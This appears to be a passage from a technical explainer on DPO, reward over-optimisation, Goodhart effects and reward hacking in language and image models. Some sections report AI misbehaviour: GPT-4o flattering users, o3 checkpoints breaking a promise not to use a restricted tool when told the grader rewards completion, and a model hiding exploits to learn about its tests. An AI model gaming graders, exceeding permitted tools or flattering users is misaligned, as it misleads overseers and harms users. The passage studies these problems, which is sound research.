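The gradient combines an imitation step toward the preferred reply with a step away from the rejected one. Both steps have the same weight, β times (1 minus the predicted preference), which is 0.1 × 0.43 ≈ 0.043 in the second row. The weight is larger when the implicit ratings put the two replies in the wrong order, and Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weight. Both replies are already fixed, so the chain rule applies without having to differentiate through a sampling step.

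A smaller β lets the policy move further from the reference model. For the policy to predict a preference with 95% confidence, the changes in the two options' log-probabilities must differ by about 29 when β is 0.1, but only by about 6 when β is 0.5.

In principle, DPO loses nothing by doing without a separate rating. The 2023 paper proves that for any Bradley-Terry rating, there is a policy whose implicit rating matches it, apart from a constant for each request that doesn't affect the best policy. DPO also did well in the first experiments, on models of up to six billion parameters. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO's. People preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time.

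In a test on film reviews, DPO got higher ratings than PPO at the same KL divergence, even when PPO trained on the true rating. The two methods have the same objective, so the gap probably comes more from the difficulty of tuning PPO than from the value of comparisons.

### When the preferred reply becomes less likely

The second and third rows of the table have the same loss, although the preferred reply became less likely in the third. DPO's loss depends only on the gap, so the loss can keep falling while both replies lose probability to other replies.

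Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, showed this with a single request and one-word replies. They trained the model OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" when asked whether it agreed with a statement. Averaged over ten runs, the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but this was harmless because variants such as "yes" gained instead.

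Their explanation involves the lists of numbers that a network uses to score words. In a much simplified example, each word has only one number, −1 for "Yes", 1 for "No" and 2 for "Never", and its raw score is that number times the network's internal state. To raise "No" relative to "Never", training must lower the state. Lowering it by 1 reduces the score of "No" by 1 and of "Never" by 2, so "No" gains on "Never" as intended, but the score of "Yes" rises by 1. This side effect is more likely when the two replies are more similar inside the network.

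The same thing can happen with whole replies. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate on one benchmark fell from 74.4% to 33.4% after DPO training meant to make it refuse unsafe requests. Removing the pairs whose two replies had the most similar internal representations in the network prevented the drop, and worked better than adding an imitation loss.

However, the preferred replies can become less likely even when the assistant improves. Developers often start by training the reference model to imitate those replies, so they are already typical of it. Almost any change from the reference model then makes them less likely on average.

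### Does DPO escape over-optimisation?

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found that training hard against a reward model can eventually make the true result worse. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found the same problem with DPO, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit.

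They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on comparisons of Reddit summaries, using seven values of β, and had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset. As the models moved further from the reference model, their win rate rose and then fell. With a weak KL penalty, the 6.9-billion-parameter model usually performed best after only a quarter of the data. The smallest model began to get worse almost immediately. The type of curve that Gao and colleagues had fitted to training with reward models also fitted these win rates well.

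Neither DPO's loss nor the accuracy of its implicit rating was closely related to the win rate, so they were of little use for detecting the decline. Correcting for length didn't remove the decline. IPO, a related method, was less affected, and at 6.9 billion parameters it showed little or no over-optimisation. It replaces DPO's loss with a squared error around a fixed gap, so a gap that is already large enough stops growing.

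DPO can go wrong without a reward model because the comparisons leave most replies unconstrained. Rafailov and colleagues give an example with three replies, in which two raters disagree about which of the first two is better and nobody rates the third. If the reference model gives the first two equal probabilities, DPO's loss is lowest whenever the trained policy does too. A policy that gives them 50% each therefore fits the data perfectly, but so does one that almost always produces the third reply, which could be nonsense.

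A policy that trains on its own samples would soon produce the third reply and get a rating for it. That rating might be wrong, but DPO gets no rating for that reply. The KL penalty doesn't fully solve this because, as Raheja and Pochhi (2026) point out in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, DPO enforces the limit on divergence only at the best solution, not during the training that leads to it.

*Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) reports on a model that has to give its output in a fixed format. With a low β, DPO often broke the format. GRPO followed it 100% of the time even with no KL penalty, because any sampled reply in the wrong format immediately got a rating of −1.

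### How well does the implicit rating generalise?

We can use a DPO-trained policy as a rater by calculating its implicit rating of any reply. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, compared such raters with ordinary reward models. They trained one of each kind from the same language model, on the same comparisons and with the same loss. The only difference was that the reward model computed its rating with an added layer, while the implicit rating came from the probability the policy assigned to the reply.

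The experiments used six language models with one to eight billion parameters and repeated each run three times. The table shows how often each kind of rater picked the better reply.

| Training data | Test | Reward model | Implicit rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | New chat comparisons | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | Chat replies, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
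| Mathematics | New comparisons from the same dataset | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | A different mathematics dataset | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The implicit rating did much worse when the wording changed but the subject stayed the same. In a smaller experiment that shows this more clearly, researchers wrote four replies that agreed with a statement and four that disagreed, then trained both kinds of rater to prefer agreement. Both ranked those replies perfectly. On paraphrases, the reward models were still right 100% of the time, but the implicit ratings were right only about 2% of the time. Random guessing would have scored 50%, so training had taught the implicit raters to prefer disagreement when the replies were worded differently.

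Razin and colleagues trace this to how each rating is computed. A reward model's rating depends on the network's internal representation of the reply, which tends to be similar for replies with similar meanings. The implicit rating depends on the probability of each word in the reply. Probabilities must add up to 1, so making one word more likely can make its synonyms less likely.

Another possible explanation was that an implicit rater must learn to write good replies as well as recognise them, which is harder. The researchers tested this with a puzzle whose solution is a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. The implicit rater told correct routes from incorrect ones 99.3% of the time, slightly more often than the reward model. It couldn't produce a single correct route, so learning to recognise good answers evidently didn't require learning to write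 them.

After chat training, the implicit rating did better when the test moved to mathematics and code, but the paper does not establish why. It is also unclear how much a poor implicit rating harms the assistant, because the rating's accuracy hardly predicted win rates in the 2024 experiments.

Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026) give more direct evidence in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*. They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model with DPO on a fixed set of comparisons, and it won 63.3% of its test comparisons on average. They then trained a reward model on the same comparisons and used its predicted probabilities as targets alongside the raters' choices, so a pair might get a target of 0.7 instead of 1. This raised the win rate to 68.0% without any new replies. Probabilities from an implicit rater worked less well, so the kind of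 rater affected the resulting policy.

A third version, iterative DPO, reached 72.7%. In each of three rounds, the current policy wrote new replies, the reward model picked the best and worst, and DPO trained the policy on those pairs. Better targets alone therefore closed about half of the gap. The test somewhat favours reward models, because another reward model of the same type supplied the preferences and judged the results.

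Relying on a reward model can also hurt performance when many training labels are wrong. With 30% of the labels reversed, iterative DPO still had a higher win rate than ordinary DPO, at 54.4% against 49.1%. With 45% reversed, its win rate dropped to 11.3%, while ordinary DPO's was 37.6%.

### Stored replies or fresh ones?

In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues tested how much it matters whether the training replies come from an old or a recent copy of the model. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on users' requests, with a reward model rating the replies, and separately on mathematics problems, with a verifier checking the answers. Ordinary DPO used replies from the original model throughout, while other versions used replies from a more recent copy of the model being trained. The chat column gives win rates on AlpacaEval,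 which uses a language model as judge and corrects for length. The mathematics column gives accuracy on Math500.

| Training | Chat | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.3% | 47.4% |
| DPO, replies from the original model | 53.2% | 53.7% |
| DPO, policy copy updated every 10 steps | 81.6% | 57.2% |
| DPO, policy copy updated every step | 83.1% | 58.7% |
| GRPO | 75.2% | 58.1% |

All the DPO versions used the same loss and the same kind of rater, so the large gap on chat comes mainly from the stored replies. With fresh replies, DPO did at least as well as GRPO. Updating the copy every 10 steps worked nearly as well as updating it every step, and it lets developers generate many replies in parallel. The experiments used only one starting model. Replies to chat requests also grew longer during training with fresh replies because the reward model gave longer replies higher scores.

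Training on fresh replies brings back the separate rating that DPO was designed to avoid, because someone or something has to compare those replies. Asking people at every training step would be far too slow, so in practice the comparisons come from a reward model, a judge model or a verifier.

### The comparison with AlphaZero

AlphaZero also turns a rating problem into an ordinary loss, by training its network to match its own search. The search provides a target probability for every legal move, which is near zero for moves it rarely visits. But DPO's loss depends only on the relative probability of the two replies being compared, so a third reply can gain probability without changing the loss.

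AlphaZero also keeps producing new targets from new games, whereas ordinary DPO keeps training on the same comparisons. DPO is closer to AlphaZero when the model generates new replies during training, especially in mathematics, where a verifier can check each answer. For advice about leaving a secure job, a reward model trained on people's earlier choices compares the new replies.

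## What happens when a model is trained hard against an imperfect rating?

A model trained hard against an imperfect rating usually improves at first. If training goes on long enough, its actual performance often levels off and then gets worse, even though its rating keeps rising. Researchers call this over-optimisation, and it is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

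### Why the highest ratings contain the most error

Best-of-n sampling is the simplest way to optimise a rating. The model writes n replies and the developer keeps the one with the highest rating, without changing the model. Suppose each rating is the reply's true quality plus an independent error, each with a normal distribution, an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The top-rated reply is then probably both good and helped by a favourable error. Because quality and error vary equally, each contributes half of the winning rating on average.

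Gao and colleagues show that, in general, the expected quality is the rating times Var(quality)/(Var(quality) + Var(error)). If quality had a standard deviation of 1 and the errors had a standard deviation of 2, the expected quality would be only a fifth of the rating. A wider search raises both quality and error, so under these assumptions it never makes the chosen reply worse on average.

This can happen if a few replies get ratings that are far too high. Suppose one reply in 1,000 contains something like a convincing fake reference, and the rater gives that reply a 10 although its quality is −3. The table shows averages for the chosen reply.

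| Replies sampled | Rating | Quality | Rating, with rare overrated replies | Quality, with rare overrated replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 4.2 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 8.0 | −1.1 |

If one reply in 1,000 is overrated, a batch of 10 contains an overrated reply about 1% of the time, but a batch of 1,000 contains one about 63% of the time. Reinforcement learning has a similar effect over many updates, because each update makes highly rated replies more likely.

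Reward models tend to make their worst mistakes on unusual replies. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), strong optimisation moves a policy toward outputs that were rare in the reward model's training data, where superficial signs of quality dominate the rating. Length is a typical example. If longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, the reward model may keep giving higher ratings to longer answers, even ones far longer than any it was trained on.

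A reward model can also be accurate on ordinary replies and still result in a bad policy. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (Higuchi, Kawata et al., 2026) traces this to the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, which multiplies each reply's original probability by e^(r/β). Suppose every reply deserves a rating of 0 and gets it, except for one that the original model writes once in a million times, which gets a 10. The average squared error is only 0.0001. Yet the best policy writes the overrated reply 2% of the time when β is 1, and 99.8% when the penalty is weakened to β = 0.5.

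### Measuring the rise and fall

To measure over-optimisation, researchers need to know the true quality of so many replies that asking people would cost too much. In 2022 Gao and colleagues replaced people with a six-billion-parameter reward model, whose rating they called the gold reward. They had this model label 100,000 pairs of replies, and used the labels to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Then they optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against each proxy and tracked the gold reward.

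They measured the amount of optimisation by d, the square root of the KL divergence from the original model. For best-of-n, the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n. The change in gold reward followed a different formula for each method:

best-of-n: d(a − bd)

reinforcement learning with PPO: d(a − b ln d)

The constant a reflects how quickly the gold reward rises at first, and b reflects how strongly further optimisation counteracts that rise. The researchers fitted both constants to the data separately for each method. The table shows results from the best-of-n formula with a = 1 and b = 0.25.

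| Replies sampled | d | Gain in gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 148 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 4.00 | 0 |

The gain peaks at d = a/(2b) = 2, which corresponds to picking the best of about 148 replies, and falls to zero at d = a/b = 4. The PPO formula has a longer decline. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, it peaks at d = 2.7 and returns to zero at d = 7.4. The PPO formula cannot be exactly right near d = 0, where its slope is infinite. Rafailov and colleagues later fitted the same logarithmic formula to DPO.

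The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 replies, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger proxies had smaller values of b, so they were more robust to optimisation. More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, proxies of every size were barely better than chance.

A larger policy did not over-optimise sooner. The six-billion-parameter policy started out better and gained less than the 1.2-billion-parameter one, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same divergence. PPO needed much more divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so a safe value of d for one method is a poor guide to a safe value for the other.

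*Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) found the same rise and fall under PPO with a different family of models, again using a larger reward model as the gold reward. This supports the general pattern, but neither experiment accounts for the errors people make. If raters prefer replies that only look correct, the gold reward contains that mistake too, and the true result could start to fall before the gold reward does.

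### How much optimisation can the comparisons support?

Gao and colleagues found no equally clean formula for the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived one in September from a simplified model. Each possible reply has a true reward drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and each reply suits a given request with probability p. Developers have M comparisons and allow the policy a KL divergence of at most K. The average gain in true reward is then at most

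σ √(2 min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

The proof combines two limits, one of which comes from the KL budget. A policy chosen independently of the rewards gains nothing on average, and a policy close to it can't pick exceptionally good replies much more often. An inequality from information theory shows that the gain is at most K/t + tσ²/2 for every positive t. This bound is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

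The other limit comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different replies, and on average at most 2pM of them suit the request. The comparisons contain no information about the remaining replies, so choosing one of those gains nothing on average. The policy can therefore do no better than pick the best of about 2pM replies, and the highest of N normally distributed rewards is on average at most σ√(2 ln N) above their mean. Adding 1 inside the logarithm covers the case where none of the compared replies is suitable.

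For example, if p is 0.001 and M is 300,000, then ln(1 + 2pM) = ln 601 ≈ 6.4. Raising the KL budget above 6.4 is useless, because the comparisons can't support a gain of more than 3.6σ. Best-of-n reaches that budget at about 1,600 replies. With ten times as many comparisons, the useful budget rises only to 8.7 and the maximum gain to 4.2σ. Doubling the useful budget from 6.4 to 12.8 would take about 600 times as many comparisons.

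This formula can't yet be used to set the right budget for a real assistant, because p only roughly measures how well comparisons carry over from one request to another. The formula also gives only an upper limit on gains, so it explains why they stop but not why they reverse. In the theory, an ideal proxy gives an average rating to every reply it has no information about, and optimising it never lowers the expected true reward. Real reward models instead extrapolate ratings for such replies, sometimes badly.

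To test the role of data, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-n reached with up to 8,192 replies. A linear function of √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons, explained 97% to 99% of the variation in that reward. When random noise changed about a third of the labels, the function still explained 95% to 96%.

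The experiment shows clearly that the benefit of more data grows very slowly, but the exact form of that growth is less certain. For the smallest proxy, ln M fitted almost as well as its square root (99.0% against 99.2%), although the square root fitted significantly better for the larger proxies with clean labels. Each increase in comparisons also added new requests, so some of the gain may have come from variety. The experiment involved selecting or reweighting replies from a fixed model instead of training a policy, and it used no human raters.

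### The GPT-4o update

On April 28, 2025, OpenAI began withdrawing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, because it flattered users. The company had finished releasing the update on April 25. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the updated model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update had added a new rating to training, based on whether ChatGPT users gave replies a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. This rating is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer replies that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened its main rating, which had been limiting flattery. In its first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Someone who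 plans to leave a secure job may give a thumbs-up to a reply that praises the plan, but will find out only much later whether the advice was good.

The tests before release mostly looked good. A small group of users seemed to like the new model, but their trial relied partly on thumbs-up ratings and preferences, the same kind of signal the model had been trained to increase. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for flattery. It released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called that the wrong decision.

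The case shows that a check can miss over-optimisation if it has the same errors as the rating. How much harm the thumbs-up signal did by itself is unclear, because OpenAI changed several things at once and described its explanation as an early assessment.

### When a model follows its grader

A policy can over-optimise a rating without containing any information about the rater. For example, it may write long replies because long replies got high ratings. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested for a more general behaviour they call reward-seeking, in which a model represents the process that grades it and adjusts its behaviour to what that process rewards, even when users or developers want something else. In one example, the user asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of text described a grader that rewarded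 even ones. The model reasoned about the grader and answered 4.

Such reasoning isn't always visible, so the researchers changed what a model had learned about its grader and watched whether its behaviour changed. They trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents. One copy's documents stated that the grader rewards completing the task at all costs and that OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The opposite preferences matter because a model might otherwise assume that users want whatever the grader rewards.

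In the test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed to complete the task. The researchers compared an early and a late checkpoint from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. The table shows how often each broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader said to reward completion | Grader said to reward honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
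| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

On 14 coding tests with neutral choices, such as single or double quotation marks, the models also sided with the grader more as training went on. Their preferences between the other authorities changed little. Training another model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat on tests raised its average shift toward the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points. A second model trained to cheat, based on Kimi K2.5, changed much less, according to *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026).

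These results come from checkpoints without safety training, so they don't show how the released o3 behaves. The trend was also stronger in some tests than in others, and the researchers cannot rule out that some difference between the documents favoured one authority. But such a difference would not easily explain the large change between the two checkpoints, since both received the same treatment.

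Reward-seeking is hard to train away because, whenever the grader rewards the right thing, a reward-seeking model behaves the same as one that does what its developers want. Penalising bad behaviour may only teach the model more about what the grader rewards. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to manipulate a rating deliberately and warned that their formulas might fail for models that could.

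### Limits, ensembles and fresh comparisons

Developers could respond to these problems by stopping optimisation before the true result falls. A KL penalty keeps the policy near the original model, where the reward model is more reliable. In the 2022 experiments, however, the gold reward at a given divergence was the same with or without the penalty. The penalty worked like stopping early, so it helps only if developers know roughly where to stop. Gao and colleagues suspected that this result depended on their training settings.

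Developers try to make the rating itself harder to exploit by training several reward models, called an ensemble, and distrusting ratings on which the models disagree. Suppose three models rate a good reply 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1, and rate a bad reply 6.0, 1.0 and 0.5. The bad reply has the higher average, 2.5 against 2.0, but the good reply wins if each is scored by its lowest rating, 1.9 against 0.5. Another method subtracts a penalty for disagreement from the average.

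*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) reports no over-optimisation in best-of-n with either of these cautious methods. Plain averaging still over-optimised when a quarter of the labels were wrong. Ensembles improved the final gold reward by up to about 30% over a single reward model, and by up to about 75% with those label errors. Under PPO, the cautious methods also needed a small KL penalty to prevent over-optimisation completely.

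Several reward models take more memory and computing time than one. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* reports that a single network with three separate output layers, which uses less of both, reached a gold reward similar to that of three full models. Neither version can detect an error that all the ratings share. If the raters overrated the bad reply, all three models would probably give it a 6.

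Developers can also collect fresh comparisons of the policy's latest replies and retrain the reward model. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit by assuming that k rounds each cover a distance of d/k with the same constants a and b. Each round then gains (d/k)(a − b ln(d/k)), and all k rounds together gain

d(a − b ln d + b ln k)

With a = 1, b = 0.5 and d = 2.7, the formula gives a gain of about 1.4 after one round and about 3.2 after four. The researchers did not test the formula, and it cannot hold for very many rounds because its predicted gain grows without limit.

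Retraining the reward model can also reinforce its errors. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, analyse what happens when the policy writes the replies used to train its next reward model. Ordinary training does not account for this influence. The policy may exploit an error in the reward model and fill the new training data with replies that reinforce it. In small simulations, this was most likely when the reward model was too simple to represent what people wanted. Gauthier and colleagues add a penalty based on how each reply would change the next reward model, and report that it prevented this collapse in simulations and with a one-billion-parameter Llama model.

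### Some errors do no harm

In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues showed in April 2026 that some rating errors don't harm training and some even help. For instance, training makes a reply with a below-average rating less likely, even if its exact rating is wrong.

A rating error can help if it lowers the rating of a mediocre but common reply. In an earlier example, three replies had ratings of 1, 0.9 and 0 and probabilities of 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2, and one training step lowered the best reply's probability from 10% to 9.7%. If the rater had mistakenly given the second-best reply a 0, the same step would have raised the best reply's probability to 11.4%. Shang and colleagues prove that when the best reply starts out rare enough, an error like this can shorten training by an arbitrarily large amount. Their proof assumes exact gradients and a very simple policy.

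They also prove that a wrong rating for a very improbable reply hardly affects training of limited length. The longer the training, the rarer the reply has to be for its error to stay harmless. This is consistent with the example of the one-in-a-million reply that took over the policy, because that example describes the best policy under the penalty, which training may take a very long time to reach.

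In one practical case, the researchers trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on requests with two rules about the form of the reply. When the rating gave partial credit, half a point for each rule, and one rule was much easier, the model could end up learning only the easier one. Rewarding only replies that obeyed both rules could teach it both. Partial credit worked well when the rules were about equally easy at the start of training, and in some other tests it succeeded where all-or-nothing ratings failed.

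The researchers also trained four language models against 13 reward models each and tested a measure of accuracy that ignores errors likely to be harmless. This measure usually predicted the true improvement better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with that improvement stayed below 0.4.

### When is a proxy impossible to exploit?

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. The paper proves that when policies can choose actions at random with any probabilities, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, except in cases where one of the two rewards rates all policies the same.

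Training against a proxy can lower the true reward even if the proxy ranks every reply correctly. Suppose replies A, B and C have true rewards of 1, 3 and 0, and the proxy rates them 1, 2 and 0. A policy that gives B 40% of the time and C 60% of the time has an expected true reward of 1.2 and an expected proxy rating of 0.8. A policy that always gives A scores 1 on both. Switching from the mixture to A therefore raises the expected proxy rating and lowers the expected true reward.

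More proxies are unhackable if the policy has only a limited set of options. For example, suppose a robot never chooses at random and can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable. One that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning just the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, which is worth more to the owner.

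The definition counts a proxy as hackable even if training would never make the harmful change. In the example with three replies, training fully on the proxy would correctly settle on B. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a looser standard. The proxy only has to correlate with the true reward on the original policy's behaviour, and hacking means that the optimised policy is worse than the original. By that standard, the best-of-n example above counts as hacking only beyond d = 4, although more search makes the result worse from d = 2 onward.

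### Why game results hold up better

If the goal is to win, the result of a game ranks policies exactly as the true objective does, so it meets the strict condition for an unhackable proxy. A chess program that wins more games against a given set of opponents has become better at beating them, however hard its developers trained it.

Game results are noisy, but unlike a reward model's errors, the noise changes from match to match. If developers test 100 equally strong chess networks in 1,000 games each, and half the games are draws, the luckiest network will look about 20 Elo stronger than average. A second match will usually show that it isn't. A reward model gives an overrated reply the same wrong rating every time, so rating the reply again doesn't reveal the error.

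Game programs also use learned ratings, which can be exploited. But when AlphaZero's search exploits an error in its network's ratings, the games lost as a result help correct the error, and the rules of the game determine who lost. Correcting an error in an assistant's reward model requires new judgements from people or another model, and they may make the same mistake.

The advantage disappears when the number being optimised isn't the result that matters. CoastRunners is also a game, but the program steering the boat was trained on points instead of on finishing the race. Training on results against one opponent can also reward a trick that works only against that opponent.

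A verifier is like a game result when its test covers everything the developers want, but tests of computer code rarely cover that much. Højmark and colleagues report that in an evaluation by METR, an independent testing organisation, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the tests it would face.

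## Is a rating easier to exploit when its derivative is followed directly?

Following a rating's derivative probably makes the rating faster to exploit, but training without the derivative can exploit it just as badly. A neural rater's derivative gives the direction in which a small change to the output raises the rating fastest. A person might not value that change or even notice it.

### Adversarial examples

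Image classifiers have the same weakness. Changes too small to see can make a classifier give a picture the wrong label. A picture changed this way is called an adversarial example.

These attacks work by adding up many tiny effects. A picture of 512 by 512 pixels has 786,432 colour values, each usually a whole number from 0 to 255. Suppose changing any value by one unit changes the rating by 0.00001, and some values have to go up to raise the rating while others have to go down. If we move every value by one unit in its helpful direction, the rating rises by 786,432 × 0.00001 ≈ 7.9, and nobody would see the change in the picture. If we choose each direction at random, most of the effects cancel and the rating typically changes by only about 0.009. The derivative gives the helpful direction for every value at once, a combination that random trials would almost never find.

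Training an image generator is a more limited attack, because it changes the model's parameters instead of individual pixels, and those changes must raise the rating across many prompts. The results are often easy to see. Kang and colleagues show pictures from four stages of training with DRaFT, which backpropagates from the rating into the generator. As the aesthetic score rose, the pictures lost the subject of the prompt and turned into abstract textures, and their backgrounds became more alike.

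### Sharp ratings

Kim and Sim treat this kind of exploitation as an adversarial attack on the reward model. They expected a rating to be least reliable where it is sharp, meaning that a small change to the picture could lower it a lot. They measure sharpness as the average of

r(x) − min r(x + ε), over all changes ε shorter than ρ

where r(x) is the rating of picture x. Finding the exact minimum would be slow, so they take one step of length ρ in the direction that lowers the rating fastest, and rate the picture again.

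One experiment used DRaFT to train Stable Diffusion 1.5 to get higher ratings from HPSv2, a model of people's preferences between pictures. Two other preference models, PickScore and ImageReward, scored the generated pictures. Their scores tended to be lower when HPSv2's rating was sharper around those pictures, with correlations of −0.80 for PickScore and −0.67 for ImageReward. The measurements span the course of training, so part of each correlation could come from sharpness and scores changing over time for separate reasons.

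Their remedy is to raise the worst rating in a small neighbourhood instead of the rating itself. Suppose one picture has a rating of 8 that a tiny change could lower to 3, and another has a rating of 6 that could drop only to 5.5. Ordinary training favours the first picture and the remedy favours the second. It applies the same idea to the generator's parameters θ, and maximises

r(x(θ + ε) + δ), where δ = −ρ ∇ₓr/‖∇ₓr‖ and ε = −ρ′ ∇_θr/‖∇_θr‖

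Here x(θ) is the picture the generator makes, δ is a small harmful change to the picture, and ε is a small harmful change to the parameters. Training computes both changes, treats them as constants, and updates the original parameters to raise the rating of the worsened picture. This does not require retraining the reward model.

The table shows results on a standard set of prompts. AlignProp is a relative of DRaFT that backpropagates through a random number of steps.

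| Training | HPSv2 (trained against) | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.02 | 21.02 | −0.147 |
| DRaFT-LV | 25.59 | 20.96 | −0.062 |
| DRaFT-LV with the remedy | 26.67 | 21.12 | 0.035 |
| AlignProp | 25.12 | 20.98 | −0.033 |
| AlignProp with the remedy | 29.59 | 21.51 | 0.268 |
| ReFL | 31.08 | 21.57 | 0.536 |
| ReFL with the remedy | 31.67 | 21.70 | 0.671 |

Ordinary DRaFT-LV and AlignProp raised HPSv2's rating but slightly lowered PickScore's, a mild sign of exploitation. With the remedy, all three ratings rose. HPSv2's rating rose more than it had without the remedy, so the remedy doesn't work simply by slowing training down. AlignProp's large gain may be partly due to steadier training. Ordinary ReFL improved all three ratings considerably, so following a derivative doesn't always lead to exploitation.

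The judges here were other reward models, which may share some of HPSv2's errors. Kim and Sim also ran a comparison with 17 people, but they consider it too small for firm conclusions.

### A critic that stopped learning

The clearest case of exploitation through a derivative comes from puzzles, where a verifier gives the true result throughout training. Han and colleagues trained their continuous language model by following the derivative of a critic that predicted whether an answer would pass. The model solved about 44% of Game24 puzzles before this training, and the table shows what happened when they changed the critic.

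| Critic | Correlation with real outcomes before policy training | Best accuracy | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full critic, updated during training | 0.93 | 58.2% | 57.5% |
| Same critic, not updated | 0.93 | 49.3% | 0.5% |
| Updated, but without full preparation on the task | 0.65 | 51.7% | 13.4% |
| Updated, but without part of its input | 0.53 | 47.0% | 12.9% |
| Updated, but started from random parameters | 0.43 | 37.9% | 4.1% |

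Without updates to the critic, its predicted success rate approached 100% while the real success rate on the same answers fell to zero. The critic had been accurate at the start, but only on the kind of answers the original policy gave. Weaker critics failed even with updates, perhaps because the policy found new errors in them faster than the updates could correct them.

This experiment doesn't show that the derivative made the collapse worse, because it didn't include a comparison policy trained against the same fixed critic with a score-function gradient.

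### Exploitation without the derivative

A language model trained with a score-function gradient collapsed almost as completely. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) describes training a model with 1.5 billion parameters on school mathematics problems. A judge model of the same size, given the correct answer, scored each solution from 1 to 5. Training without a KL penalty reduced the model's true accuracy from 37.5% to 1.9%. The same training with a rule-based verifier raised it to 72.9%, so the judge caused the collapse. In a similar run with a smaller model, the replies filled with brackets and invented HTML tags that misled the judge.

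Image generators show the same pattern. Yan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Explore or Converge?*, trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 with several methods until its aesthetic score rose from 5.5 to about 6.0. The pictures from DDPO, a score-function method, were then worse than the original model's on all ten other measures reported for both, which covered preference, diversity and how well the pictures matched their prompts. *iADD* (2026) reports that pictures from DDPO and a related method became more cartoonish and over-saturated as the rating rose.

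A rating can be exploited even if it doesn't come from a reward model. *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) used GRPO to train an image generator, rating it on how accurately it rendered written text. The text became much more accurate, but the pictures became noisy, with blurred backgrounds.

### Comparing the two kinds of gradient

A fair comparison would train two copies of a model against the same rating, one with each kind of gradient, then judge the results at the same KL divergence or the same rating. No published study seems to have done this at equal KL divergence.

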